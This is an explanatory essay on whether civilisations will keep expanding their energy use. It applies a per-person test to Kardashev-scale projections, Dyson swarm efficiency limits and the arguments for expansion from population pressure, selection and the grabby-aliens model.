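# Energy use per person and the limits of long-run growth: will civilisations keep expanding their energy use?

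## Background: energy, population and the Kardashev scale

Energy use per person is the total power a civilisation uses divided by its population. The total includes factories, farms, transport and government as well as homes. Humanity's total has risen about thirtyfold since 1800. Since the 1960s, some astronomers have projected that rise thousands of years ahead, to civilisations that use the entire output of a star, while other writers expect demand to level off or physical limits to stop its growth. These projections usually give a total in watts but no population. Dividing the total by a population (the per-person test) shows how much power each inhabitant would use, so that we can ask whether anyone would want that much or could use it.

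### Watts, joules and today's figures

Physicists measure energy in joules and power, the rate of using energy, in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A kettle draws about 2,500 watts for the three minutes or so it takes to boil, so each boil uses about 450,000 joules. A 10-watt lamp left on all year uses 316 million joules, about as much as 700 boils. One watt for a year is 31.6 megajoules (million joules), roughly the energy in a litre of petrol. Statistical offices tend to publish energy use in gigajoules (billion joules) per year. By the same conversion, 75 gigajoules a year is about 2,380 watts.

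The human body's power use is a convenient reference for comparing energy use per person. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses 8.4 million joules in 86,400 seconds, which is 97 watts, or roughly 100.

In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) converted annual totals of global primary energy (the energy in fuels, plus the output of sources such as wind and water) into average power, which was 4.95 terawatts in 1965 and 20.16 terawatts in 2024. A terawatt is 10¹² watts. Divided among about 8.2 billion people, the 2024 figure is 2,460 watts each, equivalent to the metabolism of 25 human bodies or the energy in nearly seven litres of petrol a day.

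Other sources give similar figures. The United Nations' *Energy Statistics Pocketbook* (2025) puts world energy supply in 2022 at 619.2 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) and the average at 77.2 gigajoules per person, or about 2,450 watts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* gives a lower total for 2024, 592 exajoules or 18.8 terawatts. It covers only commercially traded fuels, so it omits the firewood that households gather themselves. These differences make little difference to an argument about growth by factors of a trillion.

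Energy use per person varies widely around the world. According to the Energy Institute, the average American used 266 gigajoules in 2024, or 8,440 watts, about 25 times the average Bangladeshi's 10.6 gigajoules, or 335 watts. Qatar, which has a small population and a large gas industry, used about 23,700 watts per person. Eastern Africa used 133 watts per person, barely more than the human body itself uses, though this figure excludes firewood, which would raise it significantly.

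### Population times use per person

One identity runs through everything that follows:

**total power = population × energy use per person**

Total energy use is, by definition, population multiplied by energy use per person, so it can grow only if at least one of them grows. If population grows by a fraction *n* in a year and use per person by a fraction *g*, the total grows by a factor of (1 + *n*)(1 + *g*) = 1 + *n* + *g* + *ng*. For growth of a few per cent, the last term is negligible, so the growth rate of the total is approximately the sum of the other two growth rates (1% and 1% make 2.01%).

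The contributions of population growth and rising energy use per person vary widely between economies. According to Energy Institute figures, China's energy supply grew by 3.2% a year between 2015 and 2025 and its supply per person by 3.1%, so population growth contributed almost nothing. Africa's supply grew by 2.0% a year over the same period because its population grew, while supply per person fell by 0.4% a year. Worldwide, both factors have contributed since 1965. Population rose from about 3.3 to 8.2 billion, a factor of nearly 2.5, and energy use per person rose from about 1,480 to 2,460 watts, a factor of 1.66. Together, these increases produced the fourfold rise in total energy use.

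People who forecast endless growth usually assume that total energy use rises by a fixed percentage each year, which is exponential growth. The total then doubles at a regular interval, which in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. At 1% a year, 20 terawatts becomes 40 after 70 years and 80 after 140. Ten doublings take about 700 years and multiply the starting figure by 1,024, to about 20,000 terawatts. Each doubling adds more than all the growth before it, so growth in the early centuries looks small compared with what follows.

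Total energy use is population multiplied by energy use per person, so it can grow for ever only if at least one of those two factors does. If population levels off, 1% growth a year in the total means 1% growth a year in energy use per person, which then also doubles every 70 years.

### Kardashev's 1964 extrapolation

The best-known forecast of this kind began as a question about radio. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) recounts that Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer and early figure in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, wanted to know how powerful a signal from another civilisation would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to detect it. A transmitter that broadcasts in every direction spreads its power over an ever larger sphere, so the signal weakens with the square of the distance. Even with all the energy it had in 1964, humanity could not have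 sent large amounts of information across the Galaxy this way, but a civilisation with the power of a star could. Kardashev therefore classified civilisations by the power they command, and expected those at the lowest level, such as ours, to listen while the others transmitted.

To show that the upper rungs were not absurd, he worked out how soon humanity would reach them. He started from his estimate of world energy use at the time, 4 × 10¹² watts, and assumed growth of 1% a year. The Sun's output, which he took as 4 × 10²⁶ watts, is 10¹⁴ times larger, and the time needed is

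ln(10¹⁴) / ln(1.01) ≈ 3,240 years,

which he gave as 3,200. A galaxy of a hundred billion Suns, at 4 × 10³⁷ watts, is 10²⁵ times larger than the starting point, and the same sum gives 5,800 years. In doublings, that is about 47 to reach the star and 83 to reach the galaxy. The sizes of the targets hardly trouble a calculation like this, because the time depends only on the logarithm of the ratio. Everything hangs on the assumption that the percentage holds.

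Energy use has so far grown faster than the 1% a year Kardashev assumed. Gurovich fitted an exponential curve to the sixty yearly totals from 1965 to 2024 and got 2.01% a year; *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) gives an average of 2.14% for 1964 to 2024. At 2%, energy use would grow from Kardashev's starting point to the power of the Sun in about 1,600 years, half his figure. Gurovich says this falsifies the 1% rate. It does for those six decades, but Kardashev's estimate requires only that growth average 1% over three millennia, and he called his own estimates "unquestionably of no more than a tentative nature".

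In the same paper, a straight line that adds 0.244 terawatts every year fits the sixty points as well as the exponential does. Under the straight line, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, from about 5% in 1965 to about 1.2% now. Extended forward, the line reaches the Sun's output after 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe, while the exponential reaches it in about fifteen centuries. Past data alone will not settle which forecast is right, so any case for continued growth has to rest on reasons why the growth should go on.

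### Types I, II and III

Kardashev's three classes of civilisation are now known as the Kardashev scale, and their definitions have changed over time. In the 1964 paper, a Type I civilisation has roughly the technology humanity had at the time, Type II can harness the energy of its own star, and Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy. Read literally, the 1964 definition means that humanity now uses five times as much energy as a Type I civilisation.

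In *The Cosmic Connection* (1973), the astronomer Carl Sagan changed the spacing of the Kardashev scale to allow finer gradations. He put Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts and Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷, so each whole type is ten powers of ten above the one below. Later writers turned this into a formula, K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, with P in watts. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) applies the formula to the world's energy supply in 2025 and gets 0.73.

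The third value is the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Gurses reports that the earliest known use of this value dates from 1994. It is now the popular meaning, and Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* gives it as the usual simplification. A planet of radius *r* at distance *R* from its star blocks a disc of area π*r*² out of a sphere of area 4π*R*², so it receives a share of *r*²/(4*R*²) of the star's light. For Earth this is about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

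| | Kardashev, 1964 | Decimal scale after Sagan | Natural benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 4 × 10¹² W | 10¹⁶ W | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W (sunlight reaching Earth) |
| Type II | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 10²⁶ W | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W (output of the Sun) |
| Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 10³⁶ W | 1–3 × 10³⁷ W (starlight of the Milky Way) |

Humanity's decimal score on the Kardashev scale depends on the conventions used. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) set Type II at exactly the Sun's output instead of the round 10²⁶ watts. They therefore place humanity at about 0.67, while others give a score of 0.73 for nearly the same power.

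From here on, Type I means Sagan's 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times present use. Most published scores use this value. It equals roughly 6% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and using all 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts would leave no light for fields, forests or sea. Type II means the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III means Kardashev's 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

Nielsen points out that the original wording leaves unclear whether a Type II civilisation must use its own star or can get the same power from another source. It also doesn't specify the type of star, and a red dwarf gives out far less light than the Sun. Defining each type of civilisation by a fixed number of watts removes both problems. A civilisation that ran fusion reactors at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would then count as Type II without collecting any starlight.

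Most writers still assume that the energy would come from starlight, gathered by a Dyson swarm. This is a very large number of separate collectors, each on its own orbit, that together intercept much of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960, arguing that growth would drive civilisations to it. People also call it a Dyson sphere, which wrongly suggests a solid shell. Kardashev gave building one as his example of reaching Type II. The swarm's capture fraction is the share of the star's light that the collectors intercept. Nearly all the energy they gather ends up as waste heat, which the swarm must radiate away, so from a distance it would dim the star's visible light and glow in the infrared.

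### The question

The scale does not specify how many people a civilisation contains. A Type II civilisation with today's population would have some 2,300 times as much power per person as all of humanity now uses, while one that kept to today's 2,460 watts per person would need about 19 trillion times as many people. Population and power per person could both grow, but their growth factors would still have to multiply to about 19 trillion. The question is whether civilisations will keep expanding their energy use that much, and if not, what stops them.

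Some people expect energy use to keep growing because larger populations, new wants or machines will continue to create demand. They also argue that even if only some civilisations seek growth, those civilisations will expand to fill the available space. Others expect demand to level off because they think birth rates will fall and people will have as much energy as they want long before the supply runs out. A third group thinks waste heat, finite resources and the speed of light will end growth regardless of demand.

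## How much energy each person would have

People living on a Dyson swarm's power would share less than their star's full output. Besides the capture fraction, the division has to allow for the conversion efficiency, the share of the captured light that the collectors turn into useful energy:

**energy use per person = capture fraction × conversion efficiency × supply ÷ population**

The share of light intercepted and the share of that light converted affect the energy per person only through their product. A swarm that intercepts all the light and converts 1% of it gives each person as much energy as one that intercepts 1% and converts all of it. "Overall efficiency" below means this product.

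### Three supplies and four populations

Solar panels covering all of Earth's land would be a modest first supply. In *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024) use a yield of 5.4 watts per square metre of ground. This figure is low because it accounts for nights, clouds, losses in the panels and gaps between them. At that yield, Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land would supply 804 terawatts, 40 times what humanity uses now.

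The second supply is all the sunlight that reaches Earth, 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, with no losses. The third is the Sun's whole output, 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, at three overall efficiencies. The middle columns give watts per person. The last column gives the number of people each supply would support at today's 2,460 watts each.

| Supply | 1 billion people | 10 billion | 30 billion | 1 trillion | People supported at 2,460 W |
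|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on all land | 804,000 | 80,400 | 26,800 | 804 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁵ | 7.1 × 10¹³ |
| The Sun, 0.01% overall | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹² | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| The Sun, 1% overall | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| The Sun, 100% overall | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10²³ |

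With panels on all land, most of the figures are close to what some people already use. Ten billion people would have 80,400 watts each, between nine and ten times the American average. Thirty billion, the largest population that Kopparapu and colleagues consider, would each have slightly more than Qataris use today. A trillion people would have 804 watts each, a third of the present world average and the only figure in the table that falls below it. Even a trillion people sharing 0.01% of the Sun's output would have 38 gigawatts each, roughly what forty large nuclear reactors produce.

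If growth continues, energy use could reach some of these amounts within a few centuries. At 2% a year, it would pass what solar panels covering all land could produce in about 185 years, and the total sunlight reaching Earth in about 450. If ten billion people were alive then, each would use 17 megawatts, as much as 7,000 people use now. The per-person test therefore applies to the next few centuries of growth, well before a civilisation would need a Dyson swarm.

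### Ten billion people sharing the Sun

The United Nations' projections mostly have the human population peaking at around ten billion. If that many people shared the Sun's full output equally, each would have 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is about 1,900 times what all of humanity uses now, and more than a fifth of all the sunlight falling on Earth. At an overall efficiency of 1%, each person would still have 19 times humanity's present total, and at 0.01%, about a fifth of that total.

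Space travel gives some idea of how much energy this is. Millis (2011), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, estimated the energy needed to send a ten-tonne probe to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in about 71 years and to brake it on arrival. Propulsion with an advanced rocket would take 2.3 × 10¹⁹ joules, about thirteen days of humanity's total energy use. A person with 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts could send such a probe every ten minutes, or every 17 hours at 1% overall efficiency and every ten weeks at 0.01%. These figures leave out the energy needed to build the probes.

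Kopparapu and colleagues doubt that even interstellar travel and very large physics experiments would require a significant share of a star's output. Millis's figures support this doubt for a population of ten billion. Each person would have to launch an interstellar probe every ten minutes for life to use that much energy.

Alternatively, energy use per person could stay at its present level while the population grew to about 1.6 × 10²³. At an average of 50 kilograms each, these people would have a total mass of 7.8 × 10²⁴ kilograms, 30% more than the Earth. With an overall efficiency of 0.01%, the population would be 1.6 × 10¹⁹, still two billion times the present one.

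Even if population and energy use per person grew by the same factor, both would reach extraordinary levels. Total energy use has to rise by a factor of 19 trillion, so each would have to rise by the square root of that, about 4.4 million. The population would then reach 36 quadrillion (3.6 × 10¹⁶), and each person would use 10.7 gigawatts.

### What inefficiency costs in years

Someone who doubts that collectors could ever work well might expect poor efficiency to rule out growth on this scale, but it makes surprisingly little difference to the dates. Suppose energy use grows exponentially at a rate *r*, so that after *t* years it has multiplied by e^(*rt*). If losses reduce the available supply by a factor *F*, growth reaches the limit sooner by

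ln(*F*) ÷ *r* years.

For a hundredfold loss, ln(*F*) is 4.6, which is 230 years of growth at 2% a year. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* applies the same relation to growth from today's energy use to the Sun's total output, for which the logarithm is 30.6 and the time at 2% is 1,530 years. A civilisation that could use only 1% of the Sun's output would therefore reach its limit after about 1,300 years, and one that could use only 0.01% after about 1,070 years. A hundredfold loss always removes 15% of the time, because the growth rate cancels out.

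According to Centauri Dreams' *Five Billion Years of Solitude* (2013), a discussion of Lee Billings's book of that name, covering all of Earth's land with solar panels of 20% efficiency would supply about 7,000 terawatts, enough for energy use to grow by 2.3% a year until 2287. Raising the efficiency to 100% and covering the oceans too would extend that growth by only 125 years, to 2412. The 7,000 terawatts is nearly nine times the 804 terawatts that Kopparapu and colleagues estimate for the same land, because it leaves out most of the losses in real solar farms. At 2.3% a year, energy use would grow by that factor in about 95 years.

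The date when humanity's energy use would match the Sun's output depends far more on the growth rate than on efficiency. Millis found that world energy use grew by an average of 1.89% a year from 1980 to 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. At the average rate, humanity would reach the Sun's output in the year 3652. It would do so in 2873 if growth were one standard deviation higher, and in 21272 if growth were one standard deviation lower. That range covers more than 18,000 years, while a hundredfold inefficiency at the average rate moves the date by about 250 years.

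### What limits capture and conversion

The fraction of a star's energy that a Dyson swarm captures depends partly on how much energy people want, since a swarm can stop growing at any size. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) treats a complete sphere as supplying far more energy than people would need.

If a civilisation tried to capture all of its star's light, its collectors would shade one another. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) models a swarm on random orbits. If the collectors' total area is τ times that of a complete shell at the same distance, they intercept a share 1 − e^(−τ) of the light. With enough material for one complete shell (τ = 1), they catch 63%. Enough for two shells catches 86%, and catching 99% takes enough for 4.6. Wright finds very little gain per gram once a swarm uses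 about 10% of the starlight. A civilisation that stopped at 10% would forgo 115 years of growth at 2% a year.

Conversion runs into a different problem, which is waste heat. A swarm cannot store a star's output for long, because the accumulated energy would soon break it apart. If the energy does its work inside the swarm, the collectors warm until their outer surfaces shed heat as fast as they absorb light. For a shell of radius *R* around a star of radius *R*\* and surface temperature *T*\*, Wright's formula for the shell's temperature is

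*T* = *T*\* × √(*R*\*/*R*).

At Earth's distance from the Sun this gives about 394 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), or 121 °C.

This temperature limits how much of the sunlight's energy the collectors can convert into work. Sunlight carries entropy, a measure of disorder that no machine can destroy, so a converter must send out at least as much entropy in its waste heat. A joule of cool heat carries more entropy than a joule of hot heat, so a cooler radiator can remove the same entropy with less energy, leaving more for work. An ideal engine can turn a share 1 − *T*/*T*\* of the incoming energy into work, which is called the Carnot limit. Wright puts this limit at about 95% for a shell at Earth's distance, using rounded temperatures of 300 and 6,000 kelvin. With a radiator at 394 kelvin instead of 300, it is 93%.

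To halve the share of energy it wastes, a swarm must be half as hot, which means building it four times as far from its star, with sixteen times the area and mass. Even at Earth's distance from the Sun, a shell one centimetre thick would need about as much material as the Earth contains. Wright therefore expects swarms to be fairly small and hot.

*Slysh haloes* (2026) argues for looking for cold swarms. A computer uses less energy per operation when it runs colder, so a civilisation with plenty of material and a fixed supply of starlight would do best with a very large, cold structure. The returns are just as poor, because doubling the computing output of a complete shell takes sixteen times the mass. But if people want energy for computing, watts per person is an incomplete measure of what they get, because the same power does more computing in a colder swarm.

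Practical absorbers fall short of the Carnot limit because anything hot enough to run an efficient engine also radiates energy back to the Sun. *Photonic Maxwells demon as an energy resource* (2026) gives the theoretical limits. A single black absorber works best at 2,544 kelvin, where it radiates back about 3% of the energy it receives. An ideal engine running between the absorber and surroundings at 300 kelvin converts 88% of the rest, for an overall efficiency of 85.4%. Splitting the light by colour and giving each band its own absorber raises this only to 86.8%. If one-way optical devices instead send the returning light to a second, cooler absorber, the efficiency reaches 90%, and it approaches 93.3% as more stages are added.

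### A swarm made of silicon

Solar cells do much worse than these ideal engines. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated what a swarm of silicon cells might deliver, given the materials in the solar system and the effect on Earth. Cells become less efficient as they warm up, and according to pv magazine's account of the study, a complete sphere at Earth's distance would be at most 25% efficient, with the best semiconductor at about 400 kelvin. A larger sphere would be cooler, but it would need more material, enclose the Earth and radiate heat back at it. According to Thompson, in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, large spheres would warm the planet by 140 degrees.

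Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, covering 22% of the sphere at that radius. It would convert 4% of the Sun's output into 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts of electricity and warm the Earth by less than three degrees. In the formula, the capture fraction is 22% and the conversion efficiency is about 18%. The swarm would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. The silicon layer would be about a fifth of a millimetre thick, close to that in today's panels.

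Divided equally among ten billion people, the swarm's power would come to 1.56 × 10¹⁵ watts each, or 77 times what all of humanity uses today. Each person's share of the hardware would be 13 billion tonnes of silicon. At today's use per person, the swarm would support about 6 × 10²¹ people, whose bodies would weigh more than twice as much as the silicon. Using 4% of the Sun's output instead of all of it would end 2% annual growth about 160 years sooner.

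The estimate is based on an energy balance and an inventory of materials, and doesn't address whether anyone could build or maintain such a structure. Peters told pv magazine that a project on this scale is, "at least today, absurd and comical". Still, 4% is a reasonable overall efficiency to use in the formula, because the estimate assumes a kind of solar cell that already exists.

### The luminosity limit

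Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, propose reading the Kardashev scale as a "luminosity limit", the most energy that a civilisation could gather from starlight within a given region of space. The civilisation must always get less useful energy than the available starlight contains, because every real process loses some capacity to do work. On this view, a civilisation living on starlight could never use the full output of a star.

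The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how far below the ceiling a civilisation has to stay. If the only loss were 5%, as in Wright's example, fifteen centuries of growth at 2% a year would end less than three years early. Gurovich lists the luminosity limit as one of three independent reasons to doubt that Type II civilisations exist. By itself it is a very weak reason, since a civilisation limited to 95% of the Sun's output would look much the same to an astronomer and have almost as much energy per person.

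A civilisation could also do more work than its star's energy output, without breaking any physical law, by using the same energy more than once. Work done inside a hot shell turns into heat, and a cooler shell further out can use that heat to do more work. Wright calculates that five nested shells, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin, could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output. The colder shells are hardly realistic, though. By Wright's formula, the 10-kelvin shell would lie more than 1,500 times as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun, and if it were a centimetre thick it would outweigh the Sun. The two innermost shells alone would do work equal to about one and a half times the star's output, an increase equivalent to some 21 years of growth at 2%.

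Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis speculate about civilisations that use a star's matter as fuel, not just its light. The Sun radiates less than a thousandth of its mass-energy over ten billion years. Converting all its mass to energy over the same period would supply about 1,500 times as much. Nobody knows how to do that, and it would allow only another 365 years of growth at 2% a year.

### What the per-person test can establish

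Any forecast of total energy use is also a forecast of population multiplied by energy use per person. If humanity's energy use reaches the Sun's output and the population settles at ten billion, each person will use 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts. A forecaster who finds that figure ridiculous but still expects the total to be reached must expect a vast population. Changing the engineering assumptions does little to avoid this choice, because the required population or energy use per person stays enormous across a ten-thousandfold range of efficiency.

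But an assumption can be strange and still be true. In 1800 nobody could have listed the uses that now take up an average American's 8,440 watts, since many of them depend on machines that did not exist. Today's wants are a similarly poor guide to what people might want in a thousand years. However, energy use per person has risen only roughly fourfold since 1800, as total use has grown about thirtyfold and the population about eightfold. For ten billion people to use the Sun's entire output, use per person would have to grow by a further factor of fifteen trillion.

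An average can also mislead about who uses the energy. A few people might use nearly all of it, or machines might use it for projects that serve nobody in particular. The average would be the same in either case, so it could be absurdly high even if nobody used that much energy in their own life.

Kopparapu and colleagues describe two views of life that lead to opposite forecasts. The first is that living things evolve to use as much energy as their surroundings offer. The second is that they use as much as they need to live well, which the group puts at about 75 gigajoules a year for a human. They lean towards the second view but leave the question open. Growth leads to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts per person on the first view, while on the second that figure is a reason to think growth will stop much earlier.

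In a 1966 essay that Wright quotes, Freeman Dyson declined to argue about motives. He wrote that there is "nothing so big nor so crazy" that one technological society in a million might not feel driven to do it, if physics allows it. If Dyson was right, the per-person test cannot rule out that a Dyson swarm exists somewhere. The claim that civilisations will usually build Dyson swarms is much stronger, and it requires a motive that most civilisations would share.

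## The case that civilisations keep expanding their energy use

Most estimates of when humanity will reach the power of a star come from extending a trend. Vidal and colleagues extend the growth since 1975 and project that humanity will reach Type I around 2500. Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, apply machine learning to figures for nuclear and renewable energy and estimate about 2271 for Type I and between 3200 and 3500 for Type II. At the same assumed growth rate for nuclear power, their simulation reaches the higher of two Type I thresholds 365 years before the lower one, which is a good reason not to rely on the dates. Jiang and Das also admit that they have no full theory of the step to Type II.

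Such a theory would have to explain why people or machines would keep wanting more energy for thousands of years. Writers who expect expansion have tried to explain it by crowding, selection between groups, thermodynamics and the value of the lives that starlight could support.

### Population pressure

The idea of the Dyson swarm began with the pressure of population growth. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a short report of June 1960, Dyson argued that because industry develops over thousands of years and stars change over billions, any technological beings that astronomers happen to see have probably had industry for millions of years. Dyson supposed that by then they would have expanded to "the limits set by Malthusian principles". Thomas Malthus, an English economist, had argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until the food supply stops it. For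 an advanced species the limits would be matter and energy, and the largest supplies within reach of a species like ours are Jupiter and the Sun.

Dyson then tried to show that using them is not absurd. Growth of 1% a year multiplies "population and industry" by 10¹² in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would need as much energy as the Sun gives out in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's matter would form a layer two or three metres thick, enough to hold living space and the machinery to collect the light. Dyson concluded that, barring accidents, "any intelligent species" should be living in such a habitat within a few thousand years of industrialising. He also wrote that he was only describing what may have happened in other solar systems, not predicting it for ours, which is hard to reconcile with "any intelligent species" because that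 includes us.

Dyson lets population and industry grow together and does not say how much of the growth comes from each. But Malthusian pressure comes from rising numbers of people, so his argument implies that population would grow. At today's energy use per person, the Sun could support 1.6 × 10²³ people. They would be crowded, since each would have about seven square metres of Dyson's shell and 12 tonnes of material from Jupiter.

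To get there, population has to grow by about 1% a year for a hundred generations. With thirty years between generations, each must be 35% larger than the one before, which takes about 2.8 children per woman at today's low mortality. Malthus assumed that people with more food would raise more children. If people have fewer children as they grow richer, new energy supplies do not lead to more people, and population pressure never builds up. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) defends the expansion view but grants that humanity's numbers may well stabilise as living standards rise and birth rates fall. It argues that this need not apply to a species that has moved into space. That may be right, but it gives no reason for birth rates to rise again.

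They also reject crowding as a motive for settling other stars, because ships could never carry enough people to relieve it. At 1% growth, holding Earth's present population steady would mean sending away 82 million people a year.

Dyson soon stopped basing his argument on population. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, recounts that when readers wrote in about the 1960 report, Dyson answered that the infrared glow would be the same no matter how or why someone built the swarm. His 1966 essay, about one society in a million, claimed even less. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014) explains that he wanted to find the most conspicuous civilisation, because it would be the easiest to detect, and had no interest in the average one. That makes sense for planning a search, but it abandons the 1960 claim about any intelligent species.

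Wright suggests that a swarm of collectors could grow gradually, without a central plan, as a species spreads through its planetary system. But someone would still have to want more energy for each new collector to be built.

### Selection among groups and species

A rarer kind of civilisation could still matter if it spread. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from the observation that no beings from space live here now. He estimated that a species travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, settling nearby stars and then sending ships on from each colony, would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or in about twice that time with pauses between voyages. The Galaxy is some ten billion years old, so if many civilisations have arisen in it, their absence from Earth needs explaining.

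People have suggested that extraterrestrials are absent from Earth because advanced civilisations turn to contemplation, destroy themselves, or keep Earth as a nature reserve. Hart objected that any such explanation must hold for every species at every time, so one that works for 90% of civilisations is not enough. Even if the inhabitants of a planet around Vega preferred contemplation in 600,000 BC, their descendants must also have preferred it a thousand years later, and so must everyone else in the Galaxy.

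Suppose 10,000 civilisations decide independently, and each has a 99.9% chance of staying at home for good. The chance that all of them stay is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance that all stay, each would need a 99.993% chance of staying. With only ten civilisations, each would need a 93% chance. So the argument is strong if civilisations are common and fairly weak if they are rare. Hart concluded that they are rare, that we are probably the first in the Galaxy, and that our descendants will probably occupy most of its habitable planets.

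Wright and colleagues call the mistake he identified the "monocultural fallacy", which is to assume that every culture of every species will do what one culture might do. They add that distance divides even a single species. Once a message between colonies takes a large part of a lifetime, no government can impose restraint on every colony.

Wright and colleagues then extend Hart's argument from territory to energy. Living things can multiply exponentially until something checks them, as mould does until it reaches the edge of the dish. They define intelligence as the ability to overcome a local shortage by applying energy. People desalinate seawater where fresh water is short and make fertiliser where the soil is poor. Life on Earth captures only about 5% of the available sunlight for its metabolism, because most places lack water, phosphorus or nitrogen. An intelligent species could bring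 these to the places that lack them. With enough energy it could make up any other shortage, so ultimately only the energy supply would limit it.

Here too, energy use grows because population grows, though people need not live more crowded lives. A group that keeps multiplying eventually outnumbers those that stop, much as high-fertility communities can grow as a share of a country's population. This works only if the group's descendants keep multiplying too. Hart's own premise that cultures change over thousands of years makes that doubtful, because an expanding colony can lose interest in expansion as easily as a contemplative society can gain it.

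Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that a colony's loss of interest in expanding does not undo the colonies it has already founded. Wright and colleagues describe a deliberately slow case in which ships travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, each inhabited system launches one every 10,000 years, and the colonies drift apart with their stars. The colonies still fill the Galaxy within 10⁸ to 10⁹ years. At that launch rate, a colony that lasted 100,000 years would send out ten ships, so settlement could keep spreading as long as more than one in ten founded a colony that lasted as long.

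But filling a galaxy takes little energy. Wright and colleagues stress that colonies could do it with no population growth. Ten billion people at each of 100 billion stars, using energy at today's rate per person, would use 2.5 × 10²⁴ watts in total, less than 1% of the Sun's output. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests no route to Type III except, perhaps, Dyson spheres around most of a galaxy's stars. For that, each colony would have to raise its own energy use to roughly the output of its star, and launching ships would not cause it to do so. A colony ship would be far heavier than the probe in Millis's estimate, but a colony that launched one every 10,000 years would not need a Dyson swarm to do it.

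Distance also does not prevent restraint around a single star. A radio message crosses the diameter of Earth's orbit in about 17 minutes, so the inhabitants of a swarm could agree on a limit and check that everyone kept to it. Wright and colleagues' point about light-travel time applies much better to Type III civilisations than to Type II.

Another version of the selection argument does not depend on population growth. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, assumes that once a civilisation reaches the limits of technology, it can become more capable only by controlling more resources. It might use the energy for a vast project, such as a brain a billion light years across. Olson doubts that anyone would use it merely to fill Earth-like planets with improved humans. On this version, energy use per person grows if the civilisation still includes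 persons.

Starting such an expansion would take one self-copying probe. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) points out that everybody would have to agree to hold back, because a single decision to launch is enough to start expanding. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) argues that in a civilisation that already fills its galaxy, the slightest preference for going further at any one of 10¹¹ solar systems would be enough. Those who went would end up with nearly all the resources. Yet Olson also says that such expansion has to be rare for the model to fit what astronomers see. If one decision is enough, either civilisations are very scarce or something stops nearly all of them from making it.

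### A model of fast expansion

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, offer some indirect evidence that expanding civilisations exist. They model "grabby" civilisations, which all spread at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only where they meet one another. The model has three parameters: how often these civilisations arise, how fast they spread and how many "hard steps" their evolution took, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

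With *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all rises as the *n*th power of the time available. For *n* = 6, the middle estimate, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most intelligent life should then appear far in the future, on planets of stars that outlive the Sun, which makes humanity look oddly early. Expanding civilisations would explain this, because if they will soon fill the universe, only those who arise early can find it empty, as we do. On the best fit, expanding civilisations already occupy 40–50% of the universe and spread at more than half the speed of light, so fast that we would probably not see them before they arrived.

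The puzzle has other possible answers. For example, planets of long-lived stars may be uninhabitable, in which case we are not early. Expansion is also part of the model's definition of a grabby civilisation, not a result derived from the model, and the model does not require any particular amount of energy.

Hanson and colleagues' model also allows almost every civilisation to stay small. In the middle case, we should expect another civilisation to have arisen in our Galaxy only if more than 10,000 stay small for each one that expands. Even at that ratio, the expanders would hold nearly half the universe. A forecast about most of space can therefore be quite different from a forecast about most civilisations. Hanson and colleagues accept that our own descendants may not become expanders, and think this might even be desirable.

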